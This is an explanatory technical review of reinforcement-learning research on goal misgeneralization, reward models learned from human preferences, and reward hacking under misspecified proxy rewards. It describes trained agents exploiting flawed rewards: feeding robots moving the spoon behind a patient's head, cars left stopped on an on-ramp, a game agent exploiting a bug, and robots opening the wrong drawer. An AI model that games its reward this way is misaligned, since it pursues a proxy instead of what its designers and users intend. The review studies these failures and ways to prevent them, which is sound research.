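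Prioritized level replay keeps a store of levels (4,096 in these experiments). It alternates between estimating the agent's regret on new random levels and training the agent on stored ones. It keeps the levels with high regret and drops the others. It can replay a useful level many times, but only after random sampling has produced that level. If one level in 100,000 is distinguishing, a million random levels contain about ten, and those are the only distinguishing levels the adversary can replay.

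ACCEL does the same but also edits levels from the store. It makes 12 small random changes to each level, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting position, and keeps the edited level if its estimated regret is high. In the main experiments, the edits never moved the cheese, so they could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, but they could turn one distinguishing level into many similar ones.

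Both methods have to estimate regret, because the best possible return in a level is usually unknown. One estimator in the study, "max-latest", replaces it with the highest return the agent has ever achieved in that level, then subtracts the agent's current average return. This works in any game, but if the mouse has never reached the cheese in a level, both returns are 0, so the estimated regret is 0 too.

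The "oracle-latest" estimator instead uses the true best return, which an algorithm can calculate in these mazes. If the shortest route to the cheese takes $d$ steps, the best return is $\gamma^{d-1}$, with $\gamma = 0.999$. The best return is therefore 0.991 for a cheese ten steps away and 0.906 for one a hundred steps away. As *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes, this means exact regret is highest on the easiest levels that the agent still fails. Few real tasks allow this calculation, so the oracle shows what regret-based training could achieve with a better estimator than those now available.

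### Results in three mazes

The three games take place on a 13 by 13 grid with random walls and resemble those in which Langosco and colleagues found goal misgeneralization. In Cheese in the Corner, the proxy goal is to reach the top left corner. In Cheese on a Dish, the cheese usually sits on a dish, and the proxy goal is to reach the dish. Collecting either the cheese or the dish ends the run, so a mouse that goes to an empty dish gets no reward. In Keys and Chests, most training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, while distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests.

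Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of distinguishing levels in the generator's mixture from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and also tried 0% and 100%. They then tested the agents on distinguishing levels. To keep agents from pursuing the proxy goal, domain randomization needed a share of about 10% in Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests, and about 1% in Cheese on a Dish. With smaller shares, the agents still did well on ordinary levels but capably pursued the proxy goal in the test. The 2% that was enough in CoinRun is therefore not enough in every environment.

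In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method did well with a 1% share of distinguishing levels, and some did well with less. ACCEL with the oracle was the most robust and did well in all three games at every share above zero, even 1 in 100,000. Prioritized level replay with the max-latest estimator was generally the least robust of the regret-based methods, apart from one failure of ACCEL in Keys and Chests. In nearly every other case, the adversaries picked distinguishing levels more often than the generator produced them, as the theory predicts.

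None of the methods was perfect. When the researchers moved the cheese around a single maze, some of the trained agents failed to collect it in certain positions. Training with the regret-based methods also took about twice as long, because they had to run the agent on extra levels to estimate its regret.

Longer training gave ordinary domain randomization some of the same benefit. In Cheese on a Dish, training beyond 200 million steps gradually corrected the agent when 0.1% of levels were distinguishing. With smaller shares, the agent was still less robust after 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based agents were after 200 million.

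In the same game, the researchers encoded the dish's position six times in the network's input and the cheese's only once, to encourage the agent to rely on the dish. When they encoded each position once, all the methods were fairly robust even with few distinguishing levels. Extra copies of the dish's position made domain randomization much more likely to fail but hardly affected the regret-based methods. The 1% threshold therefore depends on this choice of input as well as on the training method.

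### When the regret estimate is wrong

In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with the max-latest estimator did worse than domain randomization. Distinguishing levels have only three chests, so the agent rarely gets a high return in them by chance, and its best return so far is a poor estimate of the highest possible return.

Suppose, ignoring discounting, that the agent opens one chest on average in a distinguishing level and has never opened more than one. Its true regret is 2, because it could open three, but the estimate is 1 − 1 = 0. In an ordinary level it opens two on average and once opened three, so the estimate is 3 − 2 = 1. The adversary then favors the ordinary level, although the true regret there is lower. Abdel Sadek and colleagues think ACCEL's edits made this problem worse than in prioritized level replay, because a more flexible adversary can shift training further toward the wrong levels.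 The failure disappeared when ACCEL used the oracle.

### What the method assumes

Engineers do not need to know the proxy goal beforehand, but the agent must be able to train on distinguishing levels once the adversary finds them. These levels do not have to come from the original generator. ACCEL, with edits that could put the cheese anywhere, prevented the failure even when the generator produced no distinguishing levels. In CoinRun, the editor would need to be able to move the coin, so someone would still have to think of moving it.

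As with the blue-shelf robot, the reward must also be correct on distinguishing levels. An error on these levels matters more than in ordinary training because the adversary picks them so often.

### When learning stalls

The strong guarantee also depends on the agent seeing the whole level. If it can't, there may be no single policy that is best on every level, and some regret becomes unavoidable. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) shows how this regret can stop an agent from learning.

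In one example, some levels are T-shaped mazes, where the agent reaches a junction and cannot see which arm holds the goal. It earns 1 for choosing the correct arm and −1 for choosing the wrong one. An agent that always turns left has a regret of 0 in one version of the maze and 2 in the other. An agent that chooses at random has an average return of 0 in both versions, so its regret is 1 in each, and no policy has a lower worst-case regret.

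The other levels are ordinary mazes, where reaching the goal earns 0.9 and failing earns nothing. An agent that fails all of them has a regret of only 0.9. The adversary therefore keeps choosing the T-shaped mazes, where the agent has nothing left to learn. The agent may never learn to solve the ordinary mazes, even though its policy satisfies the minimax regret criterion.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues extend their theorem to agents that see only part of the level, but the limit on lost return grows by the unavoidable regret in the adversary's worst mixture minus the unavoidable regret in deployment. If deployment consists of ordinary mazes that one policy can solve, this difference is 1 − 0 = 1. The limit is then at least 1, but an agent can lose at most 0.9, so the theorem doesn't exclude any possible loss.

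Beukman and colleagues' refinement solves the game in rounds. After the first round, it fixes what the agent does in every situation that can arise in the T-shaped mazes. A new adversary then looks for the highest regret among the remaining levels, and the agent may change its behaviour only in situations that the earlier levels never produce. This repeats until the adversaries have together chosen every level. Beukman and colleagues prove that each round keeps the original worst-case limit and never raises the highest regret among the levels still to be chosen.

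In the example, the agent still chooses at random at the junction, but it can now learn the ordinary mazes if it can tell them apart from the T-shaped ones. The algorithm, ReMiDi, did much better than standard regret-based training in environments with high unavoidable regret. Running it until an adversary has chosen every level is infeasible in practice, so a user has to stop it earlier.

### Better estimates of regret

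The failure in Keys and Chests reflects a wider problem with estimating regret. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) calls such errors a fundamental challenge for the field because they can lead an adversary to favour levels where the agent did badly by chance or to overlook informative ones.

When the best return is unknown, one option is to train a second agent and use its return instead. PAIRED, which *PACE* (2026) describes as the first principled method in the field, measures regret as how much the second agent outperforms the first. This underestimates regret if the second agent also plays badly. FARR trains a new policy for each setting it evaluates, which *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes takes a lot of computation when a task takes long to learn.

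Estimates of regret that take less computation use the critic's predictions of future reward. Positive value loss averages the amounts by which the agent does better than the critic predicted, counting worse results as zero. Maximum Monte Carlo compares the critic's predictions with the highest return achieved in the level. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tested both on 2,500 levels of a simulated robot navigation task. Maximum Monte Carlo correlated slightly with how often the agent already succeeded. Neither measure reliably identified the levels that the agent solved only some of the time, so much of the training was on levels the agent had already mastered. The researchers suspect that the critic predicts poorly because the robot sees little of its surroundings. In settings where they could calculate regret exactly, using it to choose levels worked well.

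They proposed ranking levels by "learnability" instead. If the agent solves a level with probability $p$, the level's learnability is $p(1-p)$. This is highest at $p = 0.5$ and falls to 0 for levels the agent always or never solves. Training on the highest-ranked levels beat the existing regret-based methods in four environments. However, learnability may be less suitable for correcting a proxy goal. A mouse that always goes to the corner almost never finds cheese placed elsewhere, so those levels would score close to 0, even though the mouse's regret there is high. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that nobody had studied learnability for this purpose.

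*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) studies levels that are rare and hard. Its mazes contain a key and a locked door, but the door blocks the route to the goal in only a small share of them. In the others, the agent can ignore the key. Older estimates of regret tend to miss the hard mazes because a maze scores high only if the agent does unexpectedly well in it or achieves a high return at least once.

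Their estimate, Maximised Negative Advantage, looks for runs in which a good position led to a bad result. If the critic's predictions $V$ are correct and actions have no random effects, regret from the starting state $s_0$ is at least

$$\max_t \left( r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \dots + \gamma^{t-1} r_{t-1} + \gamma^t V(s_t) \right) - V(s_0).$$

Suppose the critic predicts a return of 0.3 at the start. The agent picks up the key and reaches the door, where the critic predicts 0.9, but then wanders away. Ignoring discounting, its regret is at least 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, because a better policy could have reached the door and carried on. The full method averages similar estimates over the run. It also sets the score to 0 if the agent has never solved the level, since an inaccurate critic might otherwise give high scores to impossible levels.

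In the key mazes, prioritized level replay did extremely poorly with either of the older estimates and much better with the new one. Learnability also did poorly. Another method, which builds each maze as the agent explores it, did best. Its lead grew in larger mazes, but training took about four times as long.

Mead and colleagues measured whether agents could solve the mazes, not whether they had learned a proxy goal, and their regret estimate could fail to detect one. In CoinRun, the critic's predictions depended on the end of the level and not on the coin. A similar critic in Cheese in the Corner would not predict a high return next to the cheese, so the estimated regret would not rise when the mouse walked past it. Levels the mouse has never solved would have an estimated regret of 0 in any case.

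Results on simulated robots are also mixed. In *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*, Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026) compared 14 ways of choosing terrain for five four-legged robots. They tested each robot on four sets of terrain and identified the best-performing group of methods in each of the 20 tests. ACCEL, using positive value loss, was in the best group in 11 tests, and domain randomization over the full range of terrain was in none. But a simpler method that makes the terrain harder as the robot succeeds was in 13.

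On the Unitree Go1 robot, ACCEL succeeded on 53.7% of fairly easy random terrains, compared with 34.9% for domain randomization. Training only on easy terrain reached 61.6% without estimating regret. On kinds of terrain absent from training, ACCEL succeeded 45.1% of the time, compared with 38.6% for training only on easy terrain. Success meant walking far enough without falling, so these figures measure skill and do not show whether regret-based training would correct a robot's goal.

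## Robots trained on a reward learned from preferences

Regret-based training needs a correct reward in every level the adversary may pick. For many robot tasks, nobody knows how to write one. A robot that feeds a patient should be gentle, quick and tidy, and good feeding is easier to recognize than to define in code. Engineers therefore often show people pairs of recorded runs, ask which run is better, and train a reward model on the answers. The robot then learns by ordinary reinforcement learning, with the reward model's output as its reward.

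The reward model can learn a spurious feature from the preference comparisons. A robot that optimizes this reward well will then behave badly, because the fault is in the reward, not the policy.

### Fitting a reward to comparisons

A trajectory $\tau$ is the record of states and actions in a run. The reward model gives each step a number, and $\hat r(\tau)$ is the sum over the trajectory. The standard Bradley-Terry model converts two such sums into the probability that a person prefers trajectory $B$ to trajectory $A$:

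$$P(B \succ A) = \frac{e^{\hat r(B)}}{e^{\hat r(A)} + e^{\hat r(B)}}.$$

Suppose the model gives $A$ a total of 1 and $B$ a total of 2. The probability that a person prefers $B$ is then $e^2/(e^1+e^2) = 0.73$. If the person did choose $B$, training adjusts the network to make that answer more probable. Widening the gap between the totals from 1 to 3 would raise the probability to 0.95. Training uses all the pairs together and maximizes the product of the probabilities of the answers people gave.

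This can go wrong in a simplified feeding task. Let $x$ be the spoon's final position relative to the mouth, in units of 10 cm, negative in front of the face and positive behind it. The true reward is $-|x|$, which is highest at the mouth. In run $A$ the spoon stops at −2 and in run $B$ at −0.5, so the true rewards are −2 and −0.5, and a person prefers $B$ with probability 0.82.

A reward model that outputs $x$ gives both runs the same rewards as before, and therefore the same probability. No number of comparisons can distinguish the two rewards while the spoon stays in front of the face. But if the spoon ends up 20 cm behind the mouth, the true reward is −2 and the model's is +2, which is higher than the reward for any successful feeding.

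### High accuracy and poor policies

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022), the first systematic study of causal confusion in rewards learned from preferences, describes an example from a simulated feeding task. In most training trajectories, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, and the reward model learned the signed distance from spoon to mouth instead of its absolute value. It therefore rewarded the robot for moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head.

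The other two main tasks were Reacher, in which a two-jointed arm must touch a target, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. Each task has a true reward, which the researchers used to label the comparisons automatically and to judge the resulting policies. They generated 324 trajectories with a well-trained policy that took random actions between 0% and 100% of the time. Comparing every pair gave 324 × 323 / 2 = 52,326 preferences.

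| Task | Accuracy on new pairs | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 0.10 | 0.83 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 0.01 | 0.97 |

Tien and colleagues use the term "reward misidentification" for cases where a learned reward has a low error on test data, but optimizing it produces behaviour that scores poorly under the true reward. In Reacher, the arm folded up and spun very fast. In the scratching task, the robot turned the last section of its arm in circles near the itch.

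Poor policies could also result from reinforcement learning failing to optimize a good reward. To test this, the researchers used the learned reward to score both the bad policy and the good one, which had been trained on the true reward. If optimization had failed, the good policy should score higher. Instead, the bad policy scored higher, by 277 to 124 in Feeding, 45 to 3 in Reacher and 17 to 10 in itch scratching, so failed optimization did not explain the poor policies.

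The check gave a different result for Half Cheetah, a simulated running robot. With the largest dataset, the policy trained on the learned reward scored only 191 on that reward, while the policy trained on the true reward scored 816 on it, so the first policy's poor performance came mainly from the optimization. Tien and colleagues attribute the better reward model to the simplicity of the task, where the true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed.

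### What made the learned reward worse

Some of the reward model's inputs had no effect on the true reward. In Reacher, these distractor features included the speed at which each joint turned. Removing them greatly improved the policy, and performance fell almost linearly with the number left in. Removing distractors didn't help in Feeding, where the misleading feature was the spoon's position relative to the mouth. That feature does affect the true reward, but the reward model used it wrongly.

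The policy's performance also fell sharply when one simulated user chose at random according to the Bradley-Terry probabilities, even though this mislabelled fewer than 3% of pairs and the reward model's test accuracy stayed high. In general, accuracy predicted policy performance poorly. Some reward models with 99.5% accuracy on validation data produced worse policies than models with 98.5% accuracy that had trained on less data.

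Missing information was even more harmful. In one Feeding experiment, a reward model with all the relevant features produced a policy that succeeded 97% of the time. Without information about the food, the success rate fell to 4%, because the robot brought the spoon to the patient's mouth but spilled the food. A policy trained on the true reward still succeeded 99% of the time without seeing the food, so the remaining observations were enough to perform the task but not to learn a good reward.

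Larger reward models did not reliably improve performance. Performance rose steadily with model size only in the Feeding task with the largest dataset, and it fell as model size increased with the smallest datasets. Tien and colleagues compared a larger and a smaller model using EPIC, a measure of the distance between two reward functions. The larger model was closer to the true reward on the data used to train it (0.210 against 0.233) but further away on the situations the robot reached while optimizing the learned reward (0.707 against 0.598).

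### How optimization leaves the data behind

A reward model's accuracy on test pairs measures how well it ranks trajectories like those in its training data. Reinforcement learning changes which trajectories occur by shifting the policy towards situations the model scores highly, including those it scores too highly. If the preference comparisons don't include these situations, no label corrects the error, and the policy keeps moving towards them.

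For example, the spinning arm's reward model gave speed a small positive weight because high-speed states in the training data had slightly higher rewards than average. Suppose it adds 0.1 for each unit of speed, and speeds in the training data run from 0 to 5. Speed then changes the reward by at most 0.5 per step, which rarely reverses a comparison. But an arm spinning at a speed of 100 gets an extra 10 per step, far more than it could gain by reaching the target.

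Tien and colleagues tried to keep the robot's behaviour close to the reward model's training data. They trained another network to distinguish that data from the robot's new behaviour, and subtracted a penalty based on this network's output from the reward. This made performance worse, apparently because the robot learned to exploit errors in the penalty as well. The penalty network stayed fixed during reinforcement learning, so the result does not rule out other penalties.

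### More comparisons and better-chosen ones

Increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised success in feeding from 6% to 60%, but in itch scratching only from 0% to 1%. The extra trajectories came from the same process and had similar gaps. Adding an input indicating whether the robot had just made a proper scratching movement did help with the scratching task. The model could have worked this out from the contact positions and forces it already received, but had not.

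Another option is to collect comparisons from the robot's new behaviour. Tien and colleagues sampled 10 trajectories from the latest policy, compared them with each other and with the old ones, and trained the reward model and policy further. After 50 rounds, the policy was still poor even though the reward model still had a low test error.

Active preference learning is meant to select the most informative questions. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, applied it to a fixed set of recordings. They use "reward confusion" for a reward model's reliance on a spurious feature. Their benchmark has six small grid games. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when it moves and becomes calm when it stops. Calm water is a good predictor of success when agents walk straight to the goal and stop there,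 but the water also becomes calm when an agent stops anywhere else. In other games, the goal is usually in one place or the key is usually yellow.

IMPEC sorts recordings into a ranked list. It picks the recording whose rank would give the most information about the reward model's weights, and a person then compares it with a few recordings already on the list. The remaining preferences follow by logic. If the new recording is better than the third-ranked one, it is also better than the fourth. Placing a recording in a list of seven takes about three comparisons, which are enough to infer how it compares with all seven.

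With the same number of questions, IMPEC had a higher average return than ordinary preference learning in all six games, though every method did poorly in one of them. The evidence is modest, because the averages come from five training runs per game, and in a larger test IMPEC failed in 2 of 25 runs and ordinary preference learning in 6 of 25 ($p = 0.08$). Two older active methods, which choose individual pairs instead of ranking runs, often did not differ significantly from ordinary preference learning.

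Ordinary learning needed 1,500 comparisons to become as consistent as IMPEC, which Chen and colleagues describe as ten times IMPEC's data. But IMPEC needed another 150 questions to sort the runs, on top of its initial 150 comparisons, so it used a fifth as many questions in total. IMPEC may also be sensitive to wrong answers, since one mistake can put a run in the wrong place and produce several false preferences. It only chooses among existing recordings, so it cannot supply a situation that is missing from all of them.

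### Asking about what the robot has not learned

A robot can also look for gaps in what people have taught it by measuring how much each feature varies between demonstrations, as in *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026). If a person always keeps a coffee cup upright but passes a laptop at many distances, the distance to the laptop may be irrelevant, or the person may have overlooked it. The robot explains this gap and asks for new demonstrations that take the laptop into account. In a study with 12 people and a real robot arm, demonstrations collected this way improved the learned reward, while those collected without the explanation made it slightly worse on average.

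Demonstrating again is hard work, so the same researchers replaced it with preference questions in *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026). The reward there is a weighted sum of features, $w^\top\phi(\tau)$. For a question $Q$ with answer $q$, the robot calculates the expected reduction in its uncertainty about the weights:

$$I(w; q \mid Q) = H(w \mid Q) - \mathbb{E}_q\big[H(w \mid q, Q)\big],$$

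where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. It asks the question with the highest value. This works badly if the robot starts out confident in a wrong weight, because early questions go towards undoing the mistake. Merker and colleagues therefore discard what the demonstrations suggested about poorly taught features and keep the rest. They also push the weights of features that a language model judges irrelevant towards zero. If the robot is then unsure only about its distance from people, the best question shows two runs that differ in that distance.

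In simulation, the method beat standard active learning by 13% on average after five questions, and by 30.8% in the best case. Telling people which feature to consider helped further in a study with 12 participants, although the researchers gave the robot the correct list of poorly taught features. The method assumes someone has supplied suitable features. The features in these tasks included the distance to a person, which is never negative. The robot therefore could not have learned the signed distance that caused the failure in Feeding.

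A person's reasons can help as well. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, trained reward models on simulated tasks in which a robot arm must handle the larger of two cubes. Within each task, the larger cube always had the same colour. Each preference could come with a reason, such as "the cube is larger", which a language model converts into a list of numbers $\psi$. The reward model converts the trajectory into a list $\phi$ of the same length and splits it into two parts:

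$$\phi_{\parallel} = \frac{\phi^\top \psi}{\|\psi\|^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_{\perp} = \phi - \phi_{\parallel}.$$

Training makes the part aligned with the reason, $\phi_\parallel$, account for the preference. The stricter version of the method also pushes the other part to contribute equally to both trajectories.

When the researchers swapped the cubes' colours in the picking task, a standard reward model ranked 54% of pairs correctly. Adding a second training task raised this to 60%, and adding reasons raised it to 82%. With reasons for only a quarter of the pairs, accuracy was still 78%. More comparisons barely improved the models trained without reasons, but raised the accuracy of the model trained with them to 91%.

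Reasons alone were probably not enough to keep the model from relying on colour. Both tasks used the same reason, but the larger cube was red in the picking task and blue in the second one, so colour could not explain the preferences in both. With only one task, the model could in principle have stored colour in the part aligned with "larger". The study also used automatically generated preferences and reasons, and people's real reasons may be less reliable.

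### Reward models that watch the robot

Newer reward models score camera images against a written instruction, so engineers can reuse them for many tasks, but they still make mistakes of this kind. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a simulated assembly task in which the predicted reward rose during training but the robot never completed the assembly, because the model often signaled success too early.

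The problem can also occur when the success rate rises. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a reward model called Robometer to train a simulated robot to open the middle of several drawers. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but failures in which the robot opened the wrong drawer rose by 10.9 points. When the researchers instead used the simulator's record of task completion as the reward, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6 points.

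Training of this kind multiplies the frequency of each outcome by a factor roughly proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the outcome's reward and $\beta$ controls how far the policy may move from where it started. The robot initially succeeded 17.2% of the time, opened the wrong drawer 14.1% of the time and failed in other ways 68.7% of the time. If the reward is 0.6 for opening either drawer and 0.1 for other failures, with $\beta = 0.5$, the new frequencies are about 30%, 25% and 45%. Successes and wrong-drawer failures both increase because they receive a higher reward than the other failures.

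Given a random success and a random failure from the initial policy, Robometer scored the success higher 85% of the time. When the failure was a wrong-drawer case, it did so only 54% of the time, which is close to guessing. Wrong-drawer cases made up only 17% of failures, so the overall accuracy mostly reflected easier comparisons and hid this weakness.

The policies behaved similarly on a real robot arm, which opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials before training and 24.2% after training with Robometer. Luo and colleagues then edited the simulated images before scoring them, moving every object that the instruction did not name back to its original position. With this change, opening the wrong drawer no longer counted as progress, and the real arm did so in 10.8% of trials. The fix needs no extra labels, but it requires a way to redraw the scene.

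Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, blame the shortage of failures in robotics datasets, which consist mostly of successes. They compared three reward models with human judgements of real robot videos. The models ordered 72% to 77% of pairs correctly for picking up and placing objects, but only 52% to 62% for using tools. Describing typical failures in words to one of these models hardly helped. Showing it videos of failures improved its accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks, and adding a score for each moment of the video improved it by about 10% even on the hardest tasks. They did not train robots on the improved rewards, and the earlier results show that better accuracy does not guarantee better behaviour.

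### Searching harder against the same reward

Some robots use a learned reward to plan while they act. In *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026), a simulated robot starts with a policy that imitates demonstrations. At each step, the robot generates 256 variations on the policy's plan, scores them with a reward model and carries out the first part of their weighted average. A harder search gives more weight to the highest-scoring plans.

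For a drawer-opening task, one researcher compared 300 pairs of video clips. Excluding ties, the researcher's choices agreed with the true reward 97.6% of the time. The robot opened the drawer in all 20 runs with gentle search but in none with hard search, although the imitation policy alone succeeded in 10 out of 10 runs.

Bakshi and Bose prove a limit on how much the search can lose. Let $\sigma_e$ be the spread of the reward model's errors over the candidate plans. If the robot chooses equally among the best $k$ of $N$ plans, then

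$$\text{true gain} \ge \text{predicted gain} - \sigma_e\sqrt{N/k - 1}.$$

When the robot chooses among the best 128 of 256 plans, the reward can fall at most $\sigma_e$ below the prediction. If it chooses only the top plan, the shortfall can be 16 times as large, because that plan may be the one with the largest error. The shortfall therefore depends on the model's errors on the plans the robot considers, which accuracy on ordinary test pairs does not measure.

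They used this result to limit the search, after estimating the errors from 100 ranked pairs of candidate plans. This was the safest remedy they tested, but on the drawer task and another manipulation task the robot earned only 86% to 94% of the imitation policy's return, so it would have done better without searching. Labelling the planner's own trajectories helped most. Tien and colleagues had no such success with comparisons from their latest policies, though they used different tasks and trained a policy instead of planning at each step.

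## Traffic, epidemic and blood-sugar control with imperfect rewards

A hand-written reward can be flawed in the same way as a learned one. A city that wants shorter commutes may reward car speed because it is easier to measure, and in ordinary traffic faster cars usually mean shorter commutes. But a policy trained on speed can reach situations where this no longer holds, much as the feeding robot moved the spoon behind the patient's head. Two related methods try to prevent this by comparing the trained policy with a known, acceptable one.

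### Nine proxy rewards in four simulators

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents on deliberately imperfect rewards in four simulated environments. In the traffic simulator, the policy sets the acceleration of a few cars among many that drive as people do. One of the road networks has a highway on-ramp where cars merge. The epidemic simulator models the spread of COVID-19 using data from Austin, Texas. Each day the policy receives test results, but not the true number of infections, and can raise, lower or maintain the level of restrictions. In the blood-sugar simulator, the policy receives a diabetic patient's glucose level every five minutes and sets the insulin dose. The fourth environment is Riverraid, an Atari game in which the player flies a plane along a river.

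The researchers wrote nine proxy rewards with three kinds of flaw. A misweighted proxy includes the right things but weights them wrongly, for example by penalizing lane changes too little. A proxy with an ontological flaw uses a different quantity for the same idea, such as average speed instead of commute time. A proxy with the wrong scope measures only part of what matters, such as the speed of cars near the merge.

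With five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as the agents became more capable. The best-known case is the on-ramp, where the proxy was average speed. Policies with small neural networks merged their cars onto the highway, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Policies with larger networks kept their cars stopped on the ramp. Suppose 18 cars are on the highway and 2 are on the ramp. If merging slows every car to 25 metres per second, the average speed is 25. If the ramp cars stay stopped and the others drive at 30, the average is 27, even though two cars never reach the highway.

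In the epidemic simulator, one proxy reward covered health and the economy but omitted political cost. Larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. But they imposed the strictest rules when few people were visibly ill, which a real government might find hard to defend.

In four of the five cases, the true reward dropped suddenly once the network passed a certain size, so engineers who tested only smaller networks would have had little warning. But greater capability did not always do harm. When one Riverraid proxy rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, larger networks also scored better on the real game, though some agents exploited a bug that kept the plane stationary at the start of a level.

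Whether a policy counts as reward hacking in the blood-sugar task depends on which measure researchers choose as the true reward. Pan and colleagues used the patient's health risk as the proxy and the total cost of treatment as the true reward, reasoning that a poor patient might prefer the cheapest plan. Larger networks lowered the risk but gave so much insulin that treatment became more expensive. Later work on this simulator makes health the true reward and cost the proxy.

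### Correlation under a reference policy

To check whether these proxies were simply bad choices, Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between proxy and true reward over 30 runs of each policy. It was clearly positive in most cases, even where reward hacking occurred. The exception was average speed on the on-ramp network, where the correlation was negative.

A correlation of this kind depends on the driving policy. On the same on-ramp task, Laidlaw and colleagues found that higher speeds did go with shorter commutes under a reference policy that imitates human drivers. They argue that designers usually choose a proxy with some normal range of behaviour in mind, and they base their definition of reward hacking on this idea.

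The definition needs a description of what a policy normally does. The occupancy measure $\mu_\pi(s,a)$ is the share of its time that policy $\pi$ spends taking action $a$ in state $s$, with later steps discounted:

$$\mu_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\left(p_0 + \gamma p_1 + \gamma^2 p_2 + \dots\right).$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability that the policy is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $t$. The shares add up to 1. A policy's return multiplied by $1-\gamma$ is then its average reward over this distribution. From here on, $J$ stands for that average.

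Let $R$ be the true reward and $\tilde R$ the proxy, with standard deviations $\sigma_R$ and $\sigma_{\tilde R}$ under the reference policy. The proxy is $r$-correlated if

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{ref}}}\left[\frac{\tilde R - J(\pi_{\text{ref}}, \tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}} \cdot \frac{R - J(\pi_{\text{ref}}, R)}{\sigma_R}\right] = r > 0.$$

This is the ordinary correlation coefficient, computed over the situations the reference policy encounters. A policy optimized for such a proxy hacks the reward if $J(\pi, R) < J(\pi_{\text{ref}}, R)$.

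The requirement that $r$ be positive excludes absurd proxies such as the negative of the true reward, which would produce terrible behaviour but which nobody would call hacked. The threshold excludes merely mediocre policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues, under which a proxy is hackable if it reverses the order of even one pair of policies. The paper uses the less strict definition to prove that the rewards it repairs with feedback are not hackable.

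Learned rewards fit the definition too. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if a reward model's mean squared error under the reference policy is at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the true reward's variance, its correlation with the true reward is at least $1-\varepsilon$. For example, an error of 10% gives $r \ge 0.9$. But the definition doesn't limit how much the two rewards can differ in situations the reference policy never reaches. Human drivers hardly ever stop permanently on an on-ramp, so their driving provides almost no evidence about how accurate the proxy is when a car does.

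### Small changes in action, large changes in outcome

An obvious remedy is to penalize the new policy for departing from the reference policy. The usual penalty, common in training chatbots, is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies' choices of action. In a state $s$ it equals

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)},$$

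and training averages it over the states the new policy visits. It is 0 when the two policies choose alike, and it is cheap to calculate.

Laidlaw and colleagues object that small changes in action can add up. In the blood-sugar simulator, with insulin cost as the proxy reward, a policy can give only slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step and still let the patient's glucose drift far outside the healthy range.

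They also prove that no penalty of this general type can guarantee an improvement in true reward. Their proof uses a small environment in which an agent can move from a good state to a bad one but can never return. The true reward is 1 in the good state and −1 in the bad one, and the proxy reward swaps these values. The two rewards agree in other states, which keeps their overall correlation at $r$.

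Suppose the discount factor is 0.99, the reference policy leaves the good state with a probability of 1% per step, and the new policy leaves with a probability of 2%. The KL divergence between their choices in that state is only about 0.004, but the new policy's discounted time there is about a third lower. As the leaving probabilities approach 0 and the discount factor approaches 1, the divergence approaches 0 while the loss of time stays at about a third. A penalty on the difference between occupancy measures would reflect that loss directly.

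### Chi-squared instead of KL

The choice of divergence also matters. Laidlaw and colleagues recommend the chi-squared divergence:

$$\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_{s,a} \frac{\left(\mu_\pi(s,a) - \mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)\right)^2}{\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)}.$$

Suppose the new policy spends 10% of its time parked on the ramp and the reference policy spends 0.1%. This behaviour adds $0.1 \times \log 100 = 0.46$ to the KL divergence between the occupancy measures and about 9.8 to the chi-squared divergence. If the reference policy spends only 0.001% of its time there, the contributions are 0.92 and about 1,000. Chi-squared grows with the ratio between the two shares, while KL grows only with the logarithm of that ratio and so hardly distinguishes rare behaviour from extremely rare behaviour.

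It also appears in their main theorem. Let $g$ be the normalized proxy gain, meaning the new policy's improvement over the reference policy on the proxy, in units of $\sigma_{\tilde R}$. As long as the new policy does nothing that the reference policy never does,

$$\frac{J(\pi, R) - J(\pi_{\text{ref}}, R)}{\sigma_R} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(g - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

Engineers cannot measure the left side, but they can try to increase the right side. This amounts to maximizing

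$$J(\pi, \tilde R) - \lambda\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{ref}})}, \qquad \lambda = \sigma_{\tilde R}\sqrt{1-r^2}.$$

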